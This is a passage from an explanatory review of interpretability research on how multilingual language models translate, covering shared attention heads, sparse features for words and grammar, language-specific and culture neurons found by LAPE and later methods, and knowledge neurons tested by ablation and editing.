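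### The same heads in 56 directions

Zhang and colleagues and Lasnier and colleagues mostly changed what the prompt asked for. Brinton and colleagues kept the request the same and changed the sentence, which makes it possible to find heads that carry content. Given a correct translation r of sentence A and an unrelated sentence B, they measured:

M = log p(r | prompt with A) − log p(r | prompt with B)

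They then estimated how much each head contributes to M through its output at the last token of the prompt. Patching every head separately would take too long, so they used an approximation called attribution patching:

effect of a head ≈ gradient of M × (head's output with A − head's output with B)

The gradient measures how much M changes with a small change in the head's output. Eight languages gave 56 translation directions. The most influential heads were in layers 13 and 14 of Llama and layers 15 to 20 of Aya. Several heads were among the top 20 in all 56 directions, and a given head either helped in nearly all directions or hindered in nearly all of them.

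These heads matter much less when the model only has to repeat the source sentence. The leading Llama head had an average effect of 1.08 in translation but 0.14 in repetition. This is slight evidence against a simple version of the interlingua hypothesis, under which repeating an English sentence should use the same machinery as translating it. However, the model could be repeating the sentence in an easier way, by copying its tokens without using their meaning.

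For each target language, Brinton and colleagues mean-ablated the ten heads that helped most. As a control, they ablated ten random heads from the same layers, a stricter comparison than Zhang and colleagues' random heads. Ablating the most helpful heads lowered BLEU in all eight target languages and both models, by about twice as much as ablating the random ones.

Disabling the same ten heads also harmed question answering. On 400 GlobalMMLU questions per language, it reduced the model's preference for the right answer over a random wrong one more than disabling random heads did. These heads therefore aren't specific to translation, unlike the function vector.

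The effect on grammar judgements was much smaller. In Llama, the average preference for the grammatical sentence, measured as a difference in log-probability, started at 8.64 and fell by 0.092, compared with 0.069 for random heads. In Aya it fell by 0.026, less than the 0.045 for random heads. The preference fell in all eight languages for both models, which Brinton and colleagues emphasise, but this consistency isn't strong evidence because random heads also lowered the preference in seven of the eight for both models.

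Heads that *hinder* translation are more clearly linked to grammar. Disabling the ten strongest of them increased the grammatical preference by 0.179 in Llama and 0.072 in Aya, while disabling random heads slightly reduced it.

The results for grammar and question answering may differ because the tasks need different information. Choosing between *was* and *were* depends on little more than whether the subject is singular or plural, while answering a question or beginning a translation requires the model to bring the content of a longer text to the last token. The ten heads may do this for many tasks, whether or not that content is independent of language. Brinton and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis misses any heads that act at earlier tokens.

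### Learning Xhosa without translations

The interlingua hypothesis also predicts that a model can improve its translation from a language just by getting better at that language. Brinton and colleagues tested this with Xhosa, which is scarce in most training text. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and TinyAya-3B further on 100 million tokens of either Xhosa–English sentence pairs or unaligned text, which contained no translations and was 80% Xhosa and 20% English, French and German. The table gives BLEU scores.

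| Further training | Xhosa to English, Llama | Xhosa to English, TinyAya | English to Xhosa, Llama | English to Xhosa, TinyAya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.84 | 23.46 | 1.39 | 2.47 |
| Unaligned text | 24.81 | 26.64 | 2.49 | 4.00 |
| Sentence pairs | 24.88 | 27.80 | 4.25 | 3.79 |

For translation into English, unaligned text produced 99% as much gain as sentence pairs in Llama and 73% as much in TinyAya. For translation into Xhosa, it produced only 38% as much in Llama. In TinyAya it did slightly better than sentence pairs, but all these scores are so low that the difference means little.

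The comparison also favours unaligned text because only that condition included text in other languages to stop the model from forgetting them. Llama's French-to-English score fell from 43.27 to 38.87 after training on sentence pairs, but only to 42.28 after training on unaligned text. Training on sentence pairs might have worked better for Xhosa too if it had included text in other languages.

Brinton and colleagues ran similar tests on German and Thai, which Llama already translated well, and neither kind of text consistently helped. So the Xhosa result applies to a model that can already translate from other languages and mainly lacks practice in Xhosa. Brinton and colleagues leave open whether a model needs to see translations during its original training to develop shared representations.

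### Combining a word with a target language

If a model does use shared machinery, researchers should be able to find separate pieces for the meaning and the output language, and recombine them. Superposition makes single neurons poor candidates. A sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network, instead rewrites an activation x as a sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each direction v is a sparse feature, and each number f is that feature's strength. Training keeps all but a few of the strengths at zero for any given input.

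Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used such features in Gemma 2 2B. They prompted the model to translate 11 English words into Spanish, French and German. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their strengths rose and fell together across the prompt, and dropped features that often fire on unrelated text. This left groups of connected features. They combined the most influential groups by hand into a set of features for each word and each target language.

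They then disabled one set and amplified another while asking the question in different words. Replacing the features for *love* with those for *red* made the model answer *rouge* when asked for the French for *love*. Swapping the word succeeded 75% of the time, and swapping the language 98%. Swapping both at once, for example to get the Spanish *rojo* from a question about the German for *love*, succeeded 64% of the time. If the two swaps succeeded independently, both would succeed about 74% of the time, so the sets interfere with each other only a little.

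The sets of features for words all begin in the first layer, while those for target languages are mostly in the last quarter to half of the network. The source words were always English, so the experiment doesn't test whether the features for *love* also respond to *amour*. It also can't isolate an operation for translating, because every prompt asked for a translation and only the word or the target language changed.

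Disabling the translation features left accuracy at 100% on facts about countries and changes to English verbs, and lowered it to 83% on other word–language pairs. The features are therefore fairly specific, but the country and verb tasks call for English answers, so they don't test whether the model also uses its Spanish features to write ordinary Spanish.

### Grammar that several languages share

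Translation has to preserve both word meanings and grammatical information, such as the plural and past tense in "the parents were". In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for sparse features that represent such grammatical concepts in the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using annotated text in 23 languages.

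The researchers trained a probe for each language and grammatical property, such as number, gender or tense, and found the 32 features that most affected its output. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was important in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Disabling every feature that at least two languages shared reduced the Llama probes' accuracy to 61%, close to chance. Disabling only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%.

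Brinkmann and colleagues trained the sparse autoencoders on mostly English text, which might have inflated the overlap. An autoencoder trained this way is less likely to learn a feature that occurs only in Turkish, for example. They checked that the autoencoders could reconstruct activations from other languages, but a good reconstruction could still miss rare features.

The researchers tested the features by changing one at a time while Llama-3-8B translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Setting a feature to an artificial value could make the model write a verb in the past tense instead of the present, or a plural instead of a singular, usually without affecting other grammatical properties. This worked better for some properties than others, and some changes produced garbled text because the values were far outside their normal range. Some features that strongly affected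 a probe had much less effect on what the model wrote.

A model could use the shared features to carry the plural from a French sentence into a German one without a rule for that pair of languages. These features are part of general grammatical processing, since the researchers found them in ordinary text before using them in translation.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Finding antonyms is a useful comparison because, like translation, it combines a meaning, an operation and an output language. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's 2024 model, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million sparse features that approximate the neurons' computation, and mapped how these features affect one another and the answer.

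In all three languages, the model uses features for smallness and for antonyms, which together lead to features for largeness. Other features track the language of the prompt and help turn largeness into *large*, *grand* or 大. Of 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to appear in the simplified map for every language.

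Lindsey and colleagues then changed each part separately in the original model:

- Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in the language of each prompt.
- Replacing the smallness features with features for heat, also from an English prompt, produced the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- Replacing the early features that identify the language changed the output language but kept the rest of the computation.

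The synonym features had to be set to six times their normal strength, so the test pushed the model into an unusual state. The antonym features seem to work partly by changing where attention heads attend, but the map leaves out this important step because the method treats attention patterns as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues got useful maps for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their examples from those.

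English has a privileged role in this circuit. The multilingual features for largeness tend to have a stronger direct effect on English words than on French or Chinese ones, which depend more on additional features for the output language. Two results from other models fit this pattern. When Deng and colleagues disabled the Spanish features in a request to translate *love*, the most probable answer became "Love", although the model may have copied the source word. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the language heads during translation *into* English, their model still wrote in English, but the translations got worse.

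### How one model can do both

Lindsey and colleagues compare their antonym and synonym features to function vectors. This suggests how a dedicated operation and shared machinery could work together. The model could treat translation as one operation among several, all of which use the same representations of meanings and languages:

| Request | Operation | Meaning it starts from | Output language | Answer |
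|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate *fleur* into Chinese | Keep the meaning | FLOWER | Chinese | 花 |
| Give the opposite of 小 in Chinese | Reverse the meaning | SMALL | Chinese | 大 |
| Give the opposite of *petit* in French | Reverse the meaning | SMALL | French | *grand* |

Translation would then have a small component of its own, the signal to keep the meaning while changing the language. The model would also use its representation of FLOWER to answer questions about flowers, and it would choose 花 over *Blume* the same way it does in any other Chinese text.

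This would explain why the ablation results differ. Removing a function vector takes away the signal to translate, so the model can still do other tasks. Disabling Brinton and colleagues' ten heads interrupts the flow of content to the last token, so the model also gets worse at answering questions. But these results come from separate studies, one using words and the other sentences. A direct test would disable the signal and the content heads in the same model, and measure the effects on translation, antonyms and definitions of the same words.

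A model might also store some translations as direct links between words, without going through a shared meaning. Function vectors aren't evidence of such a dictionary, because a single vector works for thousands of words and can't contain an entry for each. But the interlingua results don't rule one out. Brinton and colleagues expect models to use a mixture of mechanisms, and they tested only whole sentences, which memorised word pairs would only partly translate. Very common pairs such as *fleur* and "flower" are the most likely to have a direct link. If this pair has one, disabling the shared representation of FLOWER should harm the model's ability to define *fleur* more than its ability to translate it.

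## Neurons that favour or control a particular language

If a model uses the same mechanism to choose 花 over *Blume* in a translation as in any other Chinese text, some of its components must be tied to Chinese in general. These may include attention heads selective for the target language. Researchers have also searched the MLP layers for language-specific neurons, which are active or have a causal effect mainly in one or a few languages.

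### Counting how often a neuron is active

Many of these searches use language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang, Luo and colleagues introduced in *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024). For each neuron, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on text in each language and record the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation value is above zero.
2. Divide each language's rate by the sum of all the rates, so that the results add up to one.
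3. Compute the entropy of these normalised rates, q₁, q₂ and so on:

LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …)

A low value means that one or two languages account for most of the neuron's activity. Here are two invented neurons and three languages:

| | Chinese | French | English | Normalised rates | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 30% | 1% | 1% | 0.938, 0.031, 0.031 | 0.28 nats |
| Neuron B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.10 nats |

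A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural, and 1.10 (ln 3) is the highest possible value for three languages.

Normalising removes information about how active the neuron is overall. Rates of 0.3%, 0.01% and 0.01% would also give 0.28 nats, though such a neuron is almost never active. Tang and colleagues therefore required a minimum rate in at least one language, in addition to keeping only the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. In Llama-2-70B the minimum was 51.5%, so even neuron A would have been excluded.

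The result also depends on which languages the researchers test. A neuron that responds equally to Chinese and Japanese looks specific to Chinese if they don't test it on Japanese.

### Layers and language families

In the 80-layer Llama-2-70B, Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons, mostly near the two ends of the network. The second layer has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. The researchers suggest that the early neurons help convert each language into a shared representation and the late ones help turn that representation into words.

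Newer models seem to lack the early group. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, most of the language-specific neurons are in layers 17 to 28, with a peak at layers 27 and 28. The other models also have theirs mainly in later layers. Gurgurov and colleagues attribute the difference from Llama-2 to architecture or training data, but they didn't test either explanation. In a closely related model, patching can change the language of the next token at around layers 14 to 16, so the neurons at layers 27 and 28 more plausibly help produce output in the selected language than determine which language is selected.

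Related languages share many of these neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, Swedish and Danish have 290 in common, more than two-thirds of each language's total. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) also reports more overlap within language families in Mistral and Vicuna.

Languages written in non-Latin scripts have larger sets of neurons, which overlap little with those of Latin-script languages. Tibetan has 1,492 neurons, Hindi 781 and Chinese 681, compared with 269 for French and 61 for English. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that complex writing systems require dedicated neurons. But some of these neurons may only detect characters. A neuron that responds to pieces of Tibetan script would get a very low LAPE value even if it had no effect on which Tibetan words the model produces or whether it writes in Tibetan.

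### Three kinds of damage with the same perplexity

To find out what the neurons do, researchers usually disable them and measure perplexity on ordinary text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p), where p is the probability of each correct next token

A rise in this score shows that the model has become worse at predicting the text, but not why. Suppose a model translates *fleur* into Chinese and a researcher disables some of its neurons. The table shows three possible outcomes.

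| Model | 花 | 树 ("tree") | "flower" | All other tokens | Perplexity for 花 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 1.25 |
| Lost the word | 10% | 75% | 5% | 10% | 10 |
| Changed its language | 10% | 5% | 75% | 10% | 10 |
| Became less fluent | 10% | 5% | 5% | 80% | 10 |

The perplexity is 10 in all three damaged models because it depends only on the probability of 花. Only the first has definitely lost lexical knowledge. The model that answers "flower" still retains the meaning of *fleur*, and the one that spreads its probability over unrelated tokens may retain it too.

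Perplexity can also hide a change of language, because the model receives the correct earlier text at every step. Even if it would have switched to English after one word, its next prediction is still based on the correct Chinese text.

A better test is to let the model write its own answer, then score the content and the language separately. *LinguaMap* does this without disabling any neurons. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the researchers switched only the instructions from the question's language to English. The share of Qwen-3-32B's answers in the intended language fell from 45% to 8%, but its accuracy rose from 52% to 61%. Counting only correct answers in the right language would have made this look like a loss of knowledge.

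Tang and colleagues reported perplexity and also had GPT-4 rate Llama-2-70B's written answers from 1 to 10. Disabling the Chinese neurons lowered the average score for Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46, while disabling random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Disabling one language's neurons sometimes affected another language too. Disabling the Spanish neurons lowered the French score from 4.19 to 2.57, almost as much as disabling the French neurons did (2.50).

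One example shows more about the damage than the scores do. The model had to describe standing on the summit of Mount Everest. With the Simplified Chinese neurons disabled, it wrote in Traditional characters, added an English sentence and put Latin letters into the mountain's name. The answer was less fluent but kept most of the meaning, still describing a climber who felt excited at the summit. The GPT-4 scores don't show how typical this answer is.

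### Adding to activations and multiplying them

Tang and colleagues also raised language-specific neurons to their average value for the target language. The share of Llama-2-70B's answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 87% to 99% for Chinese. Quality scores rose for five of the six languages and fell slightly for Vietnamese. In these cases the model could evidently answer in the right language, but often failed to do so without the intervention.

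Setting a neuron to a fixed value removes its normal variation from token to token. Gurgurov and colleagues therefore added the average instead:

new activation = old activation + average activation for the target language

If a German neuron has values of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 on three tokens and averages 2 on German text, replacement gives 2, 2 and 2. Addition gives 2.2, 2.6 and 2.4, which keeps the differences between the tokens. To suppress the language of the question, they multiplied the activations of its neurons by zero (ordinary zero ablation) or, in some cases, set them to a small negative value.

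They tested this on six simple questions in 21 languages, without specifying which language to answer in. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B answered in the target language when they used the largest sets of neurons (the 5% with the lowest LAPE values). DiffMean is a common steering method that adds the difference between the average activations for the target language and for all the others.

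| Change to the target-language neurons | On its own | With the question's language suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Add the average | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Replace with the average | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| DiffMean | 37.5% | 51.2% |

It worked best for languages that are well represented in training data, such as Chinese, Japanese and German. The replies in the published examples are sensible, so the model could still process the meaning of a question when the neurons for its language were disabled. For example, the model replied in Japanese that it was well when asked in German how it was, and replied in German that it came from Germany when asked in Russian where it was from.

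The automatic test checked only the language of the output, so a nonsensical answer could still count as a success. Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that the fluency of the forced answers needs more study, particularly in languages with less training data.

Gurgurov and colleagues disabled Llama-3.1-8B's neurons for several languages in turn and asked it 70 English questions. When they disabled the English neurons, the model answered a few questions in Spanish, French or Russian. Once they had disabled the French neurons too, the answers that changed language were mostly in Russian. Some answers stayed in English even with the English neurons disabled, so the model doesn't depend entirely on the neurons that LAPE selects.

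If these neurons held much of a model's word knowledge, strengthening them should help it understand the language, but the evidence is mixed. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) reports a negative result. Gurgurov and colleagues describe it as limited improvement on reading and inference tasks from replacing the neurons' activations or fine-tuning the neurons. When they added to the activations instead, translation and question answering improved modestly in many cases, but the effects on reading comprehension and inference were mixed.

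### Activity without necessity

LAPE measures when a neuron is active, not whether the model's output depends on it. In January 2026, Le and Li proposed *CRANE*, which instead starts from each neuron's contribution to the output. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards one layer at a time, dividing an output score among the components that contributed to it and keeping the total the same at each layer. This gives every neuron a relevance score for each text.

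They then looked for neurons whose relevance is concentrated on a few texts in one language but not in others. Their measure of concentration is kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (relevance − mean)⁴ ÷ (standard deviation)⁴

A neuron whose relevance is 1 on half of the texts and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 1. If its relevance is 1 on only one text in a hundred, its kurtosis is about 98. The measure therefore favours neurons that are highly relevant to only a few texts. A neuron that contributed equally to every Vietnamese text could be essential for Vietnamese and still get a low score.

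The causal evidence therefore comes from the ablations, not the selection. Le and Li set the selected neurons' outputs to zero in Llama-2-7B and compared the effect with that of zeroing LAPE neurons and the same number of random neurons. The table gives accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Neurons disabled | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) |
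|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by LAPE | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by CRANE | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Vietnamese, random | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |
| Chinese, chosen by LAPE | 45.9% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
| Chinese, chosen by CRANE | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Chinese, random | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

Disabling the neurons that LAPE identified barely affected accuracy, which supports the objection that a neuron can be active for a language without being necessary for it. The evidence that CRANE finds better neurons is strong only for Vietnamese. Disabling its Chinese neurons harmed Chinese less than disabling random neurons did, and it harmed Vietnamese more than Chinese.

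Even the Vietnamese neurons matter for other languages. Without them, accuracy in Vietnamese fell to the level of guessing, but the model also lost about half of its margin over guessing in English and two-thirds of it in Chinese. The English and Chinese tests, MMLU and C-Eval, are also knowledge exams, while the Vietnamese test, Belebele, measures reading comprehension, so neurons that help with reading in any language could look specific to Vietnamese. Using Belebele for all three languages would have avoided this problem, since it exists in English and Chinese too.

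The drop probably wasn't caused by a change of output language, because the model only has to choose an option. The model could have stopped understanding Vietnamese words or become worse at the task in general. When Le and Li disabled the same neurons in the chat version of the model, accuracy fell from 40.7% to 28.7% in Vietnamese but only from 47.2% to 44.3% in English. This gives some support to the idea that the damage was to Vietnamese rather than to general task performance.

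### Comparing whole distributions of activation

Treating a neuron as either active or inactive discards most of the information in its activation values. Suppose a neuron is active on every token in every language, but its values are around 3 in French and 1 in other languages. LAPE gives it the highest possible entropy, even though its value alone is enough to identify French text.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), published in September, instead compares all of a neuron's values in one language with all of its values in another:

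overlap = ∫ min(p₁(v), p₂(v)) dv

Here p₁ and p₂ are the neuron's distributions of activation values v in the two languages. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. The method divides the languages into the two groups that overlap least and treats the smaller group as the neuron's own languages. The researchers kept the neurons whose groups were most clearly separated.

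To test the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages. Per neuron, this damaged the prediction of Wikipedia text in the target language 4.9 times as much as the same change to LAPE neurons. Averaged over seven languages, replacing the activations of one language's neurons roughly tripled the model's perplexity on that language and barely affected the others. As a control, the researchers changed the activations of random neurons in the same layers by equally large amounts relative to their normal variation. This did only about 1% as much damage, so the size of the change alone can't explain the effect.

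Chinese was an exception. Most neurons that respond to Chinese also respond to Japanese, and the few that respond only to Chinese had almost no effect. Replacing 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese damaged both languages. A search for neurons specific to Chinese would have missed them.

The researchers also measured accuracy on Belebele. It fell by an average of 4.9 points in the target language, from 47.0%, and hardly changed in other languages. The model therefore kept more than three-quarters of its margin over guessing while its perplexity tripled. If it had lost the meanings of most words in the language, its accuracy should have fallen much further. Much of the damage probably affects how the model writes the language, though a multiple-choice test can't show whether it would write in the wrong language or just ungrammatically.

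Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell further, by 9.4 points. The model has to work through these problems step by step, so poor writing could have led to wrong answers even if it understood the questions.

The method also suggests why LAPE finds so few English neurons. LAPE counts positive activation values, so it misses the 63% to 72% of English neurons found by comparing distributions that have a negative average activation on English text. Many of these may be better described as neurons for languages other than English. Tang and colleagues had instead thought that the dominant language might need fewer neurons of its own.

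The researchers tested the English neurons by steering translations. They set neurons for the source language to their average activation on other languages, and neurons for the target language to their average activation on that language. The table shows how often the output was in the intended language, averaged over six languages paired with English.

| English neurons used | From English into another language | From another language into English |
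|---|---|---|
| 61 chosen by LAPE | 1% | 97% |
| 68 with a positive average | 15% | 96% |
| 68 with a negative average | 76% | 43% |

Neurons that are active in English text can thus make the model write English, but suppressing them isn't enough to make it write another language. Switching from English to another language depends mainly on the neurons that LAPE ignores. As in Gurgurov and colleagues' experiment, the score measures only the output language, not whether the translations were correct.

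### Neurons that move states into and out of a shared space

A language-specific neuron might help by moving the hidden state to a different region of activation space. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked for neurons that do this in three models, including the 32-layer Llama 3 8B. In the early layers, sentences in different languages form separate groups. In the middle layers, the groups move closer together, and sentences with the same meaning tend to have similar neighbours whatever their language. The groups separate again towards the final layers.

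For each layer, Tezuka and Inoue calculated the centre of the states for one language, such as Japanese. They defined the centre of the shared space as the average over Japanese sentences and their English translations. Each neuron then got a score:

score = average of [similarity(state + neuron's output, centre) − similarity(state, centre)]

For example, suppose the state is (1, 0) and the centre lies in the direction (1, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.71. A neuron that adds (0, 0.5) to the state raises the similarity to 0.95, so the neuron's score is 0.24.

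Tezuka and Inoue searched layers 1 to 20 for neurons that move states towards the shared centre and layers 21 to 32 for neurons that move them back towards one language. Neurons in the first group mostly aren't specific to one language. Dutch and Italian, for instance, share about 86% of their top 1,000 (a Jaccard index of 0.75). Neurons in the second group are more specific and lie mainly in the final layer. Some of the late neurons that LAPE selects may therefore move states back towards one language.

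Tezuka and Inoue disabled the top 1,000 neurons that lead into the shared space, about 0.2% of the total. After that, the model's representations of sentences with the same meaning in two languages were no longer much more alike than those of unrelated sentences. Disabling random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect. This is fairly direct evidence that the top neurons help to represent meaning in a form common to both languages.

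Question answering also got worse, but in an unexpected pattern. Tezuka and Inoue took questions that Llama 3 8B had answered reasonably well and measured how many words its new answers shared with the reference answers (an F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match).

| Change in F1 | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer neurons disabled | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
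| Random neurons disabled | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The original scores were about 0.65 in all four languages, but they fell much less in Japanese and Korean than in Dutch and Italian. This is unexpected, because Japanese and Korean start further from English in the model's activation space and so should depend more on neurons that move them towards a shared space centred partly on English.

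A right answer in the wrong language is also scored as wrong. If the model replied "Germany" to an Italian question whose reference answer was *Germania*, it would get zero. Accepting answers in any language would show how much of the loss in Dutch and Italian was due to lost knowledge.

### Culture neurons

Language and culture are hard to separate because text about a country's customs is often in that country's language. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) tried to separate the neurons for each. They collected proverbs, survey statements, stories and other material for six cultures, each paired with one language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. They applied the LAPE formula to this material with cultures in place of languages, and separately applied ordinary LAPE to Wikipedia text. Finally, they subtracted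 one set from the other:

"pure" culture neurons = culture neurons − language neurons

Across four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, an average of 56.7% of the culture neurons remained after the subtraction, mostly in the upper layers. Disabling these neurons raised perplexity on text from the corresponding culture about 76% as much as disabling all of that culture's neurons. It had little effect on text from other cultures, and disabling random neurons had almost no effect on text from any culture.

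The results show that LAPE's language neurons don't account for everything specific to these collections of text, but the rest isn't necessarily cultural. Both searches kept only the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. A strongly German neuron that fell just outside that 1% on Wikipedia text could fall within it on the cultural material and be classed as purely cultural. The material also includes dialects, slang and poetry, so a neuron that responds to informal German could be mistaken for one that responds to German culture.

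Perplexity makes the effect of the ablations equally ambiguous. Disabling a model's Danish culture neurons might remove the meaning of a Danish proverb, or it might only make the model worse at predicting the informal wording. Namazifard and Galke note that their evaluation needs more tests of behaviour. One such test would be to ask the model about Danish customs in English and about English customs in Danish. If a neuron represents Danish culture independently of the language, disabling it should worsen only the answers about Denmark.

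## How concentrated the knowledge of a single word is

A language can have hundreds of neurons specific to it, but a single word might depend on very few. At one extreme, one neuron could link *fleur* to 花, and disabling it would remove that translation and nothing else. At the other, thousands of neurons could each contribute a little to the translation while also helping to process many other words. The "dog" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the first possibility look plausible, but the model may not need that neuron to produce the word, even though the neuron can force it into the output. Disabling a neuron is a more direct test of whether the model needs it, although superposition and redundancy can both make the result misleading.

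### Overlapping codes and spare neurons

Superposition makes features share neurons, while redundancy gives a feature more neurons than it needs. A model can have both.

Suppose a model recognises eight words with five neurons, A to E. Each word activates its own combination, and a later component recognises a word when at least two of that word's neurons are active. *Fleur* uses A and B, *neige* uses A and C, and *eau* uses B, C and D. The other five words use A+D, A+E, B+E, C+E and D+E. No two combinations share more than one neuron, so the later component can tell the words apart as long as only one word is active at a time.

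| Neurons disabled | *fleur* (A, B) | *neige* (A, C) | *eau* (B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Recognised | Recognised | Recognised |
| A | Missed | Missed | Recognised |
| B | Missed | Recognised | Recognised |
| C | Recognised | Missed | Recognised |
| D | Recognised | Recognised | Recognised |
| B and D | Missed | Recognised | Missed |

The model needs neuron A to recognise four of the eight words, but a researcher who disabled A and tested only *fleur* would think it was a "flower" neuron. Three neurons take part in recognising *eau*, but the model still recognises it after losing any one neuron, so a researcher who disabled neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered for that word.

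McGrath and colleagues found backup layers that increase their contribution after an ablation. But the spare neuron for *eau* doesn't have to change, because it was already active in the intact model.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. They used BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. The prompt "The capital of Ireland is" has the same form as a translation prompt, although it tests a fact rather than a word's meaning. Both give a word and a relation, and the model has to supply another word.

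They gave each neuron an attribution score:

attribution = a ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Here a is the neuron's normal activation, P(v) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is v, and P′ is the slope of P. The integral adds up the changes in this probability as the activation rises from zero to a. Since only one neuron changes, the score is P(a) − P(0). If the right answer has a probability of 0.55 normally and 0.30 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.25.

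In this form, the attribution score equals the effect of zero-ablating a single neuron, so it has the same limitation. B, C and D would all score zero for *eau*.

A high score on one prompt could reflect the wording instead of the fact. To reduce this problem, Dai and colleagues used several steps:

1. Write several different prompts for the same fact.
2. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score.
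3. Keep only the neurons that pass on most of the prompts, starting with a threshold of 70%.

This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. The researchers adjusted the threshold in step 3 until the average for each relation was between two and five, so the small number isn't evidence that BERT stores facts in so few neurons.

Pairs of facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while pairs with different relations shared 0.09. Some of the neurons therefore seem to belong to the relation more than to any one fact.

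Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active changed it by less than 2%. These are relative changes, so the average drop would take a 60% probability to about 43%, which often leaves the right answer as the most likely one.

Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by editing the neurons' output vectors:

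new output vector = old output vector − old answer's embedding + 8 × new answer's embedding

This made the new answer the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, while editing random neurons never did. As with the editing method ROME, a successful edit is little evidence that the edited neurons had stored the old fact.

### What changes when researchers edit them

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to English grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the plural determiners *these* and *those*, and another for the singular *this* and *that*. Disabling the plural neuron also made other plural words less likely, including *both* and *several*, which the search hadn't used.

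However, the edits rarely changed which word the model preferred. On one test, BERT chose the right determiner every time before the edit and 94.8% of the time afterwards, the largest drop among the four tests of this kind they list. For facts, they cite earlier results in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Redundancy could explain these small effects, since the rest of the model may be able to supply the answer without the edited neurons.

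Niu and colleagues also found that the plural neuron affects *scattered*, which usually accompanies plural nouns but doesn't require them, as in "scattered rioting". They conclude that such neurons follow patterns of co-occurrence, and that these patterns aren't knowledge. This objection is weaker for lexical knowledge, which includes a word's associations. They note that *scattered* occurs more often with plurals because of its meaning, so the neuron could hold part of the model's knowledge of the word without representing a rule of grammar.

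Their results with synonyms are harder to explain away. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a *toothache*, but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After another edit, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued a sentence beginning with "Ottawa" by calling it the capital of Canada. The edits evidently changed a link from one expression to another without changing everything the model knew about the subject. A similar edit to *fleur* might change its Chinese translation without changing the French translation of 花.

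### Concepts, relations and the language of the prompt

A neuron that scores highly on "The capital of France is" could be responding to France, to the relation "capital of", or to the English wording. Guerin, Nefdt and Chemla (2025), in *Qualifying Knowledge and Knowledge Sharing in Multilingual Models*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in BERT, OPT, Llama and Gemma models. They found that some knowledge neurons encode single concepts, such as France or Paris, while others respond to several things and are much harder to interpret. The knowledge neurons listed for a single fact can therefore differ in what they encode.

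Guerin and colleagues also compared prompts in ten languages and found some neurons that appear in all ten. They interpret this as a sign that the languages partly share a system for retrieving facts.

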